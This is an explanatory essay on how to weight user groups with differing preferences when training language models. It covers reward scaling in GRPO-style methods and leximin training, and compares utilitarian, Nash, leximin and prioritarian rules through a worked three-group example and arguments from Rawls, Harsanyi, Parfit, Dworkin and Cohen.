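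Suppose one group is decided and another is nearly indifferent. The decided group's best and worst answers differ in reward by 4, so its members pick the better one 98% of the time. The nearly indifferent group's answers differ by 0.2, so its members pick the better one 55% of the time. Both groups start at a DPO loss of 0.693. The lowest loss they can reach, their floor, is 0.090 for the decided group and 0.688 for the nearly indifferent group. The last column shows how much the nearly indifferent group's full improvement, from worst answer to best or from starting loss to floor, counts when the decided group's counts as 100.

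| Scale | What counts equally for every group | Nearly indifferent group |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | The same change in log-odds | 5 |
| Loss divided by initial loss | The same fraction of the starting loss | 0.8 |
| Logarithm of the loss | The same percentage fall in the current loss | 0.4 |
| Reward divided by its spread | One standard deviation of reward | 100 |
| Reward divided by its range | The whole distance from worst to best | 100 |

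Dividing each loss by its initial value, as GradNorm does, doesn't change the groups' relative weights if they all start at $\log 2$. Taking logarithms of the losses gives the decided group more weight as its loss falls. When both groups' losses reach their floors, the decided group has 7.6 times the weight of the nearly indifferent group. The Nash rule instead takes logarithms of the gains and ignores their scale, so the nearly indifferent group has as much influence as the decided one.

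Dividing rewards by their standard deviation and dividing them by their range give the same result when there are only two answers, but the results can differ widely when there are more. Suppose one group rates half of 100 answers 1 and half 0, while another rates 98 of them 0.5, one 0 and one 1. Both ranges are 1, but the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.07, so dividing by standard deviation stretches the second group's rewards about seven times as much as the first's.

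A single answer can also change the range a lot. If the developer adds one answer that the first group rates −9, the group's range grows tenfold and its other preferences count a tenth as much, while its standard deviation only about doubles. With losses, using the range also requires estimating the floor. The nearly indifferent group's loss can fall by only 0.005, so an error of that size in its floor could double the group's apparent room for improvement or eliminate it.

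A developer can also keep only the order of the rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GOPO, a method that ranks a model's answers and ignores how far apart their rewards are, on the grounds that comparisons reliably establish only the order. Ranking avoids reading too much into the reward model's numbers, but it treats minor and important preferences the same.

### Standard-deviation scaling in reinforcement learning

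Many developers already divide rewards by their spread, usually for the sake of stable training rather than fairness. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model answers each prompt several times, and the "group" in the name is this set of answers, not a group of users. An answer with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

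For a pass/fail reward with success rate $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by it multiplies the signal by about 10 at a success rate of 1% and by 2 at 50%. The factor of 10 requires many answers per prompt. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that a single success is multiplied by nearly 3 in a set of 8 answers and by up to 10 in sets of 64 to 128. If every answer fails, all the rewards equal their mean, and the prompt gives no signal. With 8 answers and a 1% success rate, this happens 92% of the time.

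Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, criticised division by the standard deviation for giving extra weight to questions that are too easy or too hard. They report that their version without it, Dr. GRPO, maintained reasoning performance while using fewer tokens. But they also removed a separate answer-length bias, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the division.

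It is easy to overstate this bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes nearly decided prompts as getting the most emphasis and evenly split ones as getting the least. That is true of the multiplier but not of the update as a whole. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for pass/fail rewards the update equals

$$s\,(\bar g_+-\bar g_-)$$

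where $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are the average directions that would make the passing and the failing answers more likely. Without the division, $s^2$ replaces $s$. If the directions are equally far apart, a prompt with a 50% success rate has about 25 times the influence of one at 1% without the division, and about 5 times with it. The division narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it.

Bay and Yearick also applied their formulas to 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates. The division increased the share of the training signal that came from extremely easy or extremely hard problems, from 13.9% to 24.7%. With 8 answers per problem, 44% of the answer sets gave no training signal.

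The division also implies a particular welfare function. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that dividing makes training maximise approximately the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average success rate $p$. Raising a success rate from 1% to 2% then counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. But raising it from 98% to 99% counts as much as raising it from 1% to 2%, so this objective doesn't consistently favour the worst off. Training only on sampled answers that pass maximises approximately $\log p$, which makes the step from 1% to 2% count about 68 times as much as the step from 98% to 99%.

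Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer either function to $p$ itself, because a sufficiently capable model would reach a 100% success rate on every question under any of the three. That argument fails for user groups who want opposite things, because no model can satisfy all of them.

Suppose each prompt comes from one user group, and an answer passes if a member of that group approves of it. A group that rejects every answer has no influence on training, with or without division by the standard deviation. A group whose members approve at random passes about half the answers, so its updates are scaled as strongly as possible, but their direction is random. Standard-deviation scaling therefore treats these two kinds of unsatisfiable preference in opposite ways and helps neither group.

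### Scaling several rewards separately

When a developer adds several rewards together before dividing by the standard deviation, different combinations can produce the same signal. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give an example with two pass/fail rewards and two answers. If one answer totals 0, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other passes one test and totals 1 or passes both and totals 2. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) makes the general point that with two answers, the division preserves only which one has the higher reward.

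GDPO (a different method from Group Distributional Preference Optimization, which has the same abbreviation) scales each reward separately and then adds the results. In the example, an answer that passes both tests now gets an advantage of 1.41. When used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, GDPO reached an average accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and 80.7% of its answers were correctly formatted, compared with 76.3%. Dropping the division gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted answers, so an unscaled sum can also fail badly.

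Scaling each group's rewards separately gives a slight preference the same weight as a strong one. Suppose group 1 rates two answers 0.9 and 0.1, while groups 2 and 3 both rate them 0.50 and 0.52. The totals are 1.90 and 1.14, so the first answer scores higher under GRPO. After separate scaling, each group counts equally, so the two nearly indifferent groups outweigh group 1 and the second answer scores higher.

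Equal scales also don't guarantee equal progress. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems correctly and to keep its answers within a length limit. The length limit was the easier goal, and halving its weight barely changed how often answers exceeded it. Rewarding short answers only when they were also correct worked better. On one hard test, accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

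*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the plain sum of the rewards but divides it by a number based on the correlations between them. This stops a reward with a large scale from dominating the denominator. In coding tests with four sizes of model, CorrGRPO's average score was 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than GRPO's. GDPO's was within 0.2 points of GRPO's at three sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest. But CorrGRPO divides all the rewards on a prompt by the same number, so it changes how much the prompt counts without changing how much each reward counts relative to the others. If the rewards came from user groups, the developer would still have to choose their units.

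Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, scale rewards separately for each user group. To give all groups equitable learning signals, they subtract the group's average reward over training so far and divide by the standard deviation of its rewards over the same period. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) similarly justifies separate statistics by arguing that pooling users gives each of them the wrong baseline and scale.

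In a test on predicting which film a user would watch next, the method of Wang, Peters and colleagues raised accuracy from GRPO's 71.9% to 75.7%. The gap between the best- and worst-served clusters of users fell only from 12.5 to 11.3 points. But the reward was mainly for correct predictions and meant the same thing for every cluster, so the test doesn't show whether the method can put preferences on one scale when they aren't already comparable.

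The new method also may not correct the imbalance it is meant to fix in the paper's own pass/fail example. Under GRPO, groups with pass rates of 90%, 10% and 50% have average signals of 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0. If a group's pass rate is the same on every prompt and stays constant, its historical standard deviation equals the one GRPO uses, so the new method leaves the three signals unchanged.

### Equal say

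Economists and philosophers faced the problem of putting different people's utilities in common units long before machine learning. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, if individuals and society all satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, because doubling the numbers that represent someone's utility and halving their weight leaves every social choice the same. Harsanyi thought people could compare utilities by imagining themselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes. That comparison is a judgement about people's lives that can't be made from their choices alone.

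Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, look for a purely statistical way to set a common scale. Their main case is a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to weight each theory's judgments by its probability. This requires a common scale for choice-worthiness, the strength of the reasons for an option. They argue that the scale should give equally probable theories equal influence, and tentatively conclude that the choice-worthiness values each theory assigns should have the same variance.

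They argue against equalising the range with the example of Sophie, who has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The utilitarian theory's scale runs from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony. The absolutist theory classes nearly every option as either permissible or forbidden. If the ranges are equal, one lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Then Sophie should not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her confidence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%. Equalising the variance shrinks the absolutist theory's scale relative to the utilitarian one, as in the example with 100 answers.

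Their first formal argument for equal variance is geometric. With $n$ options, a theory is a point in $n$-dimensional space, and each coordinate is the choice-worthiness of one option. A theory that rates all options equally has no influence on the decision, so another theory's distance from the nearest such point measures its influence. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's ratings. For two options, a theory that rates them −4 and 1 has five times the influence of one that rates them 3 and 4. Scaling all theories to equal variance puts them at the same distance and so gives them equal influence.

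The second argument borrows the idea of voting power. When a person becomes very slightly more confident in a theory, the expected decision improves by that theory's own standards. Equal variance is the only scaling that makes this improvement the same for every theory. Both arguments depend on how one defines "equal say". Other measures of distance lead to scalings that equalize the range or the average distance from the median. Counting only how often a theory changes the decision, rather than by how much, leads to a scaling that equalizes the average difference between options.

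Amartya Sen had already objected that several scalings look equally fair, so choosing one is arbitrary. A second objection is that some theories regard less as being at stake, and that fairness is owed to people, not theories. This second objection applies only partly to user groups. Their members are people, who can have a claim to an equal say, but a group that barely cares about an answer has a weak claim to override one that cares a great deal.

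Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord make an exception for a theory that rates all options equally, since scaling it would mean dividing by zero. As a result, a group's influence jumps from nothing when it is exactly indifferent to as much as any other group's when its rewards have a standard deviation of just 0.001. Practical versions of GRPO add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and a larger constant would smooth the jump. With a constant of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.001 becomes 0.01 after scaling, while one of 2 becomes 0.95. The developer would still have to decide how weak a preference must be before it loses influence.

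The result also depends on which options the variance is calculated over. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish narrow scaling, which equalises the variance within each decision, from broad scaling, which equalises it across all the decisions a person might face. They prefer broad scaling because narrow scaling can't reflect that a decision has higher stakes under one theory than under another. Narrow scaling can also rank A over B, B over C and C over A. GDPO scales narrowly, within each prompt. With two answers per prompt and one reward per user group, it amounts to a majority vote among the groups, which can produce the same kind of cycle. Wang, Peters and colleagues use a group's whole history, which is closer to broad scaling and lets a group count for more on the prompts it cares about most.

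However, broad scaling rewards strategic answers. A group that cares equally about four questions could double its influence on one of them by claiming to be indifferent about the other three. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong notes that no scaling is immune to lying unless it lets one party dictate the outcome or allows outcomes when another would be better for everyone. He also says that his search for a principled scaling with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord failed in a certain sense.

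## Utilitarian, maximin and leximin rules when one group can barely be satisfied

A developer who has put every group's satisfaction on one scale must still decide how much effort to give a group that training can hardly help. The utilitarian rule gives that group nothing if the same effort would do more good elsewhere. Leximin gives the worst-off group all the effort it can use before turning to the next. An example with invented numbers shows how much these rules differ, and how an algorithm that always trains on the worst-off group can waste effort even though none of the rules requires it to.

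### Ten units of training for three groups

Suppose a developer has ten units of training effort to divide among three user groups of equal size, and each group's satisfaction can range from 0 to 1. Effort spent on one group doesn't affect the satisfaction of the others.

| Group | Starting level | Gain per unit | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

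A reaches its ceiling after five units, while B and C each need all ten. Each ceiling is therefore the best the group could get if the developer served it alone, and a group's regret is its distance from that ceiling. The rules lead to these outcomes:

| Rule | Units for A, B, C | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0, 10, 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| Nash | 0, 8.5, 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.825 | 0.66 | 1.785 |
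| Minimax regret | 0, 5.56, 4.44 | 0.30 | 0.678 | 0.778 | 1.756 |
| Leximin | 5, 4.44, 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.622 | 0.622 | 1.594 |
| All effort on the lowest level | 10, 0, 0 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.35 |

For the utilitarian rule, only the gain per unit matters. B gains the most and can use all ten units.

The Nash rule needs a fallback. Here it is zero satisfaction, so the rule maximises the product of the three levels, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms. A unit of effort adds to that sum in proportion to the group's gain per unit divided by its level. If $b$ and $c$ are the units for B and C, the two groups balance when

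$$\frac{0.05}{0.40+0.05b}=\frac{0.04}{0.60+0.04c},\qquad b+c=10$$

The solution is $b=8.5$ and $c=1.5$, where both ratios are 0.061. A's ratio is $0.01/0.30$, or 0.033, so A gets no effort. If the fallback is instead the model before training, the rule maximises $0.01a\times0.05b\times0.04c$. The constants don't affect the best split, so each group gets a third of the effort, and the levels for A, B and C are 0.333, 0.567 and 0.733.

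Leximin first raises the lowest level as far as possible, which takes five units and brings A to 0.35. B is then the lowest group that can still improve, and it reaches C's level of 0.60 after four more units. The last unit raises both B and C to 0.622.

Under minimax regret, groups A, B and C start with regrets of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.40. The first two units go to B and lower its regret to 0.40, level with C's. The other eight are split between B and C and lower both regrets to 0.222. A receives no units because its regret is never the largest.

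The bottom row shows an algorithm that always trains on the group with the lowest level. A's ceiling of 0.35 is below B's starting level of 0.40, so the algorithm trains only on A, and the last five units improve neither group. MaxMin-RLHF would behave this way if its rewards were on this scale.

Maximin permits this waste but doesn't require it. It ranks outcomes only by their lowest level, which is 0.35 in both of the last two rows, so how the developer uses the other five units doesn't affect the ranking. Leximin ranks its own outcome higher because B gains 0.222 and C gains 0.022 while A stays the same. To follow leximin, an algorithm has to detect when the lowest group has stopped improving and then move on to the next.

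### Training a leximin model

*Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) turns leximin into a training method for regression models and classifiers. The paper calls a model lexifair if its highest group error is as low as possible, its second-highest group error is as low as possible among models that meet the first condition, and so on through all the groups.

The second-highest error is awkward to minimise directly. Suppose one model has errors of 0.5 and 0 on two groups, and another has errors of 0 and 0.5. The second-highest error is 0 for both models, but a half-and-half mixture of them has errors of 0.25 and 0.25, so mixing two good solutions gives a bad one. Diana and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting sums of errors:

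1. Find the lowest value that the highest group error can take.
2. Keeping every group within that limit, minimise the largest sum of any two groups' errors.
3. Keeping both limits, minimise the largest sum of any three groups' errors, and continue until all groups are included.

In the three-group example, let a group's error be 1 minus its satisfaction. The first stage shows that A's error can't go below 0.65. In the second stage, the two highest errors add up to at least 1.028. Since A's error can't fall further, this stage can only reduce B's error, and C's as well once B's has fallen to the same level.

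Each stage is a game between a learner and an auditor. The auditor sorts the groups by error and finds the set of worst-off groups whose total error most exceeds its limit. It puts equal weight on the groups in that set, or no weight on any group if the model meets all limits. The learner then updates the model using those weights. With 20 groups, sorting 20 numbers saves the auditor from checking more than a million possible sets. The final regression model averages the parameters from all rounds, while the final classifier picks at random among the learner's models.

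Diana and colleagues prove that the method is efficient when the loss is convex, as in linear and logistic regression. For classifiers, they assume a procedure that solves ordinary weighted classification problems. In practice, that procedure is usually a heuristic. In the regression version, the number of rounds grows roughly with the inverse fourth power of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes about 16 times as many rounds. The regression guarantee doesn't extend to optimizing a language model's parameters, because the loss isn't convex in them.

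They also prove that a model close to lexifair on the training data is close to lexifair on new data. If every group's training error is within $\beta$ of its true error, a tolerance of $\alpha$ grows to at most $\alpha+2\ell\beta$, where $\ell$ is the number of levels the developer optimises. With three levels and $\beta=0.02$, the tolerance grows by up to 0.12, more than twice the most A could gain. The training error of a small group with few comparisons could easily differ from its true error by 0.02.

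Small measurement errors can also change which model leximin selects. Suppose one model has errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three groups, and another has errors of 0.502, 0 and 0.5. Exact leximin selects the first model. But if the developer overestimates the lowest possible highest error by 0.001, a half-and-half mixture of the two becomes acceptable, with errors of 0.501, 0.25 and 0.25. The mixture halves the second group's error but raises the third group's from 0 to 0.25. Diana and colleagues therefore accept any model that is nearly optimal for some set of small tolerances, rather than requiring errors close to those of the exact solution.

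A tolerance can also limit how many units the developer gives a group that improves slowly. If the developer accepts 0.34 for A instead of 0.35, one more unit goes to B and C, which reach 0.644. With a tolerance of 0.05, A gets no units and B and C reach 0.733. The developer would have to check that the tolerance doesn't start over with each training run, since A could then miss a small improvement every time.

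### Why equal errors can help nobody

Many definitions of fairness in machine learning require groups to have equal error rates. In the three-group example, A can't rise above 0.35, so the developer would have to reduce B and C to 0.35 or less to make the groups equal. Both would end up below their starting levels, and A would gain nothing compared with maximin.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, point out that a model that minimises the highest group error never gives any group a higher error than a model that equalises errors across groups. They also note that existing algorithms for equalising errors can require negative weights on some training examples, which reward the model for getting those examples wrong.

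On data about bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups, the equal-error model had higher errors than the minimax model in winter and autumn and the same errors in the other two seasons. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people arrested in Florida will reoffend, the equal-error model was worse for every group. Its group errors were all between 0.38 and 0.39, while the minimax model's ranged from 0.295 to about 0.325. These are errors on the training data, which each method was optimising, so errors on new data could differ.

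Reducing the highest error can still raise the error for other groups. When Diana and colleagues predicted violent crime rates in American communities, ordinary training produced the lowest error, 0.005, for communities where white residents were the largest group, and the highest for those where Black residents were. The minimax model brought the highest error down to just under 0.02, but the error for white-plurality communities rose to slightly below that level, and average error across all communities increased. This is a trade-off because the worst-off group gained something, whereas equalising errors on COMPAS did not help the worst-off group.

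Their second algorithm lets a developer choose a point along this trade-off by setting a limit on every group's error. The algorithm then minimises average error within that limit. A group's extra weight grows while its error is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. In the three-group example, a limit of 0.65 leads to levels of 0.35, 0.65 and 0.60. The total is slightly higher than under leximin, but C gets no improvement. A limit of 0.70 allows the utilitarian outcome. A cannot meet a limit of 0.60, so its extra weight would keep growing throughout training.

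Removing the last of a group's errors can raise overall error especially sharply. On the COMPAS dataset, Diana and colleagues also limited each group's false positive rate, the share of people who didn't reoffend that the model predicted would. A model can bring this rate to zero for every group by predicting that no one will reoffend, but its overall error is then 0.44. Allowing a rate of up to 0.05 lowers the overall error to 0.39.

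### How much a small gain may cost

John Rawls gave the best-known defence of priority for the worst off in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asks which principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own talents or position in society. He argues that they would judge institutions by how the worst-off person fares, since any of them could turn out to be that person. Amartya Sen had suggested the leximin tie-break a year earlier, and Rawls accepts it for cases that need a more specific principle.

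Sen also proposed an axiom about people who get little from resources. It requires that a person who is worse off than another at every level of income get more income. In the three-group example, with effort in place of income, A is worse off than B, and B is worse off than C, whenever they receive the same amount, so the axiom requires A to get the most effort and C the least. Of the five outcomes in the table, only leximin's meets this condition.

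In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond stated a related axiom in terms of welfare levels. If a change affects only two people, helps the worse-off one and hurts the other, but leaves their order the same, the new outcome must rank at least as high as the old one, however small the gain and however large the loss. Under this axiom, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.60 ranks at least as high as the utilitarian outcome of 0.30, 0.90 and 0.60, and so does 0.301, 0.41 and 0.60. A complete ranking must be leximin if it satisfies Hammond's axiom, treats everyone alike and always ranks an outcome higher when someone gains and nobody loses.

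Critics of Rawls focused on the unlimited losses that his principle could impose on other people. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975) describes a doctor with enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer. Rawls's principle gives the drug to the patient with cancer. In another case, society can either teach advanced mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for it, or give a person with a severe intellectual disability training that would help only trivially. Harsanyi says the principle requires the training, even if many other people had to give up higher education for it.

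In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), the economist Kenneth Arrow describes medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, but are so expensive that they reduce everyone else to poverty. Maximin seems to require these procedures.

The three-group example has a mild version of this problem. Leximin uses half the effort to raise A by 0.05; otherwise B and C would both reach 0.733 instead of 0.622. If A gained only 0.001 per unit, leximin would put all ten units into A, bringing it to 0.31 and leaving B and C where they started. But if A gained nothing, leximin would put no units into A. So the allocation of all ten units depends on whether A's gain per unit is exactly zero, which a developer could never measure. Harsanyi similarly objects that someone who used maximin for personal decisions would have to turn down an excellent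 job in another city because the plane might crash, however unlikely a crash was.

According to Arrow, Rawls dismissed such cases because he thought they would not occur in practice. Rawls assumed that societies are close-knit, so that improving the prospects of better-off people continuously improves those of the worst off. Arrow answers that a government can easily help the rich at the expense of the poor, for example by cutting top tax rates and welfare payments together. And if everyone's satisfaction rose together, maximin and the utilitarian rule would lead to the same policies. Training can sometimes work this way. In Shaham and colleagues' translation experiments, the largest model did far better on Hindi when it also trained on other languages. The rules lead to different choices when groups compete for effort or capacity, as they do in the three-group example.

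Rawls also appealed to Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and never merely as means. On this view, denying someone help because others would benefit more treats that person as a means. Harsanyi replies that refusing someone a resource they had no prior claim to doesn't use them for anything. He adds that if it did, sacrificing one person's important need to another's trivial need would be worse.

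Rawls's argument may also not apply to training weights. As Arrow notes, Rawls meant the principles to govern the choice of social institutions, not each decision about who gets what. A developer could use leximin to decide which groups to include and what minimum standard to promise them, and use another rule to divide effort within a training run.

### When the utilitarian rule favours one group

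The utilitarian rule has the opposite weakness. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, which gets so much more satisfaction from resources than anyone else that maximising the total means giving it everything. In the three-group example, B is a small utility monster, since it gets all ten units even though it starts with more than A. If B had no ceiling, it would also get the next thousand units. A scale that stops at 1 prevents this, but only once B has reached its ceiling.

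Arrow argues that if people differ in how much satisfaction they get from wealth, a utilitarian would have to shift wealth to those who get the most satisfaction from it. He sees a parallel in maximin, under which society could end up judging every distribution by the welfare of someone who can't get much pleasure from anything, even though extra income would hardly help that person. Either rule can therefore let one unusual group determine what everyone gets.

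Behind the veil of ignorance, someone with an equal chance of belonging to any of the three groups could expect satisfaction of 0.600 under the utilitarian rule and 0.531 under leximin, but leximin would raise the worst possible result from 0.30 to 0.35. Harsanyi argues that a rational person would maximise the expected value and so choose the utilitarian rule. Rawls thinks extreme caution is reasonable when a whole life is at stake and the probabilities are unknown. His argument is weaker when what is at stake is the quality of a chatbot's answers, although some users may depend on those answers for medical or legal help.

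### Priority with a limit

Parfit, in *Equality or Priority*, describes a view between these extremes. It begins with an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines having one healthy child and one with a painful disability. Moving to a city would help the disabled child, while moving to a suburb would help the healthy child considerably more. Parfit represents the choice with these numbers:

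| | Healthy child | Disabled child |
|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 |

A utilitarian would choose the suburb because its total is higher. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the disabled child, though other considerations could outweigh that urgency. Parfit calls this idea the Priority View, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. On this view, a person's claim depends on their own level and not on how they compare with others. Parfit compares this to people at high altitudes, who find it harder to breathe and would even if nobody lived lower down.

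Unlike leximin, the Priority View allows a large enough benefit to a better-off person to outweigh a small benefit to someone worse off. It doesn't specify how large, and Parfit says people have to use their judgement. Applying the view also requires a common unit of benefit, whereas applying leximin only requires knowing who is worse off.

A formula from Arrow can make the degree of priority explicit. Arrow uses it to show that maximin is the extreme case of a utilitarian rule for people who dislike risk, but the same formula can represent moral priority. It maximises

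$$-\sum_i U_i^{-a}$$

where $U_i$ is the satisfaction of group $i$ and $a$ is a positive number. A small gain counts in proportion to $U_i^{-(a+1)}$, so a group at half another's level has four times the priority at $a=1$ and eight times at $a=2$. In the three-group example, the outcomes are:

| Value of $a$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 0.30 | 0.825 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.324 | 0.723 | 0.647 |
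| 2 | 0.35 | 0.648 | 0.602 |
| Without limit | 0.35 | 0.622 | 0.622 |

The top row matches the Nash rule with a fallback of zero, and the bottom row matches leximin. At $a=1$, A gets 2.35 of the ten units. A stops receiving effort when B's level is about 2.24 times A's. At that ratio, a gain for A counts five times as much as one for B, which exactly offsets A's slower progress. For Nagel's children, $a=1$ narrowly favours the city, while the Nash rule chooses the suburb.

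If A improved very slowly, gaining only 0.001 per unit, it would get nothing even at $a=2$, whereas leximin would give it everything. A developer can therefore give a badly served group considerable priority without committing to pursue every improvement for it, however small.

The Priority View also explains what is wrong with the equal-error model on COMPAS. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that making everyone equally badly off is an improvement in at least one respect. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection, and the Priority View avoids it because lowering B and C benefits nobody. *Another Defence of the Priority View* says that the objection has considerable force but isn't decisive, since it isn't absurd to see something good in equality even when everyone is badly off.

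### Costly tastes and bad luck

Many philosophers think it matters why A is hard to satisfy, though nothing so far depends on the reason. The best-known case is someone who needs fine wine and exotic food to be as happy as another person is on bread and beans. Equalising satisfaction would give the person with expensive tastes a larger income. Rawls objects that people have some control over their tastes and should take responsibility for them.

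Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality*, adds that people value satisfaction differently. Two scholars may both care about creative work, but one may be willing to give up more pleasure and reputation for it than the other. Making them equally happy would leave them unequal in what they care about most. Dworkin therefore prefers equality of resources. If effort were the only resource, each group would get a third of it. The resulting levels would be 0.333, 0.567 and 0.733, the same as under the Nash rule with the original model as its fallback. But Dworkin also treats disabilities as a shortage of resources, so a group whose members have disabilities could be entitled to more than a third.

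*On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen, 1989) argues that the important distinction is between choice and bad luck. Dworkin's character Louis deliberately develops a taste for plovers' eggs and old claret, and Cohen agrees that others needn't pay for it. But Cohen also describes Paul, who loves photography but can't afford it, and Fred, who can afford the fishing he loves. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography because Paul couldn't help hating fishing, but Dworkin's theory would not.

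Cohen's distinction separates user groups that a training algorithm cannot distinguish. One group may improve slowly because its members have decided to accept answers only in a constructed language they learned as a hobby, and another because its members speak a language with few written texts. Both could have A's numbers, but on Cohen's view only the second has a claim to extra effort. Cohen admits that many cases are unclear, such as habitually grumpy people, who may or may not be responsible for their grumpiness. A developer who sees only comparisons will usually know even less about why people want what they want, and members of one group may have different reasons.

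Cohen also argues that satisfaction can't be the only measure. Someone whose legs are paralysed should get a wheelchair even if they are unusually cheerful. Similarly, a developer may owe blind users answers that work with a screen reader, however highly those users already rate the model. Cohen also agrees with Rawls that pleasure in discriminating against others shouldn't count in a theory of justice. If A is hard to satisfy because its members want the model to demean B, the developer has no fairness-based reason to raise A's satisfaction.

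Some people need more resources to reach an ordinary level of well-being. Cohen compares a kidney patient who needs dialysis with a shopper who buys food at an expensive store out of laziness. Refusing to cover the shopper's extra costs is fair, because other people would otherwise pay for avoidable waste. One might also refuse to pay for the dialysis because it takes too much from everyone else, but Cohen points out that this isn't an argument from equality. Similarly, a developer who gives A nothing because B gains five times as much is appealing to efficiency, which may be a good reason but doesn't show that the result is fair to A.

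### Ceilings that result from neglect

A group's ceiling often depends on the developer's earlier decisions. A's members may be hard to satisfy because the model trained on little text in their language, because hurried annotators labelled their comparisons, or because the model's input doesn't show which users belong to A. A developer who then puts less effort into A because its ceiling is low is using past neglect to justify more neglect. Declaring A unsatisfiable also saves the developer the cost of investigating further.

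Reported satisfaction can hide neglect as well. Prospect's review of *Sovereign Virtue*, a later book by Dworkin, mentions Sen's observation that men often learn to expect more from life than women do, so men need more resources to be equally satisfied. A group that has learned to expect little from technology might therefore give a poor model good ratings. Because its measured satisfaction would be high, every rule in the table except the utilitarian one would give it less effort than its treatment warranted.

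Suppose the developer could spend three of the ten units on better data for A, which would raise A's gain per unit to 0.05 and its ceiling to 0.65. Under leximin, the other seven units would bring A and B to 0.525 and leave C at 0.60. This would raise the lowest level from 0.35 to 0.525 and the total from 1.594 to 1.65. If the developer measured regret against the new ceiling, A's starting regret would be 0.35 instead of 0.05. B's 0.50 and C's 0.40 would still be higher, so under minimax regret the developer would serve B and C first, but A would get about 0.85 units instead of nothing.

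Under the utilitarian rule, a developer would not make this investment, because spending all ten units on B gives a higher total, 1.80. With 30 units, the developer would make it, because B and C would reach their ceilings either way and the better data would raise the total from 2.25 to 2.55. An investment that looks wasteful in one training run can therefore be worthwhile for a developer who expects to train many models.

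One reply to the argument from neglect is that extra training weight can't correct faulty comparisons, so a developer can hold A's weight steady during training and still owe A better data. Another reply is that the members of B and C didn't cause the neglect. In the example, the investment lowers B from 0.622 to 0.525, and B was not well served before. The developer therefore has a reason to pay for the new data from its profits instead of the shared training budget.

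Some groups have low ceilings because their members persistently disagree, and others because they want things the model should refuse. The developer could test whether A's low ceiling instead results from neglect by collecting a small amount of careful new data for A and checking whether the ceiling changes.

Cohen's account also suggests what to do after such a test. People who couldn't have avoided a disadvantage but could now overcome it can ask others to subsidise the effort. They can't expect compensation for leaving it in place unless overcoming it would cost more than the compensation. The developer should pay for better data for A if it costs three units, but if it costs 30, a cheaper remedy, such as access to human experts or a separate specialised model, might serve A's members better.
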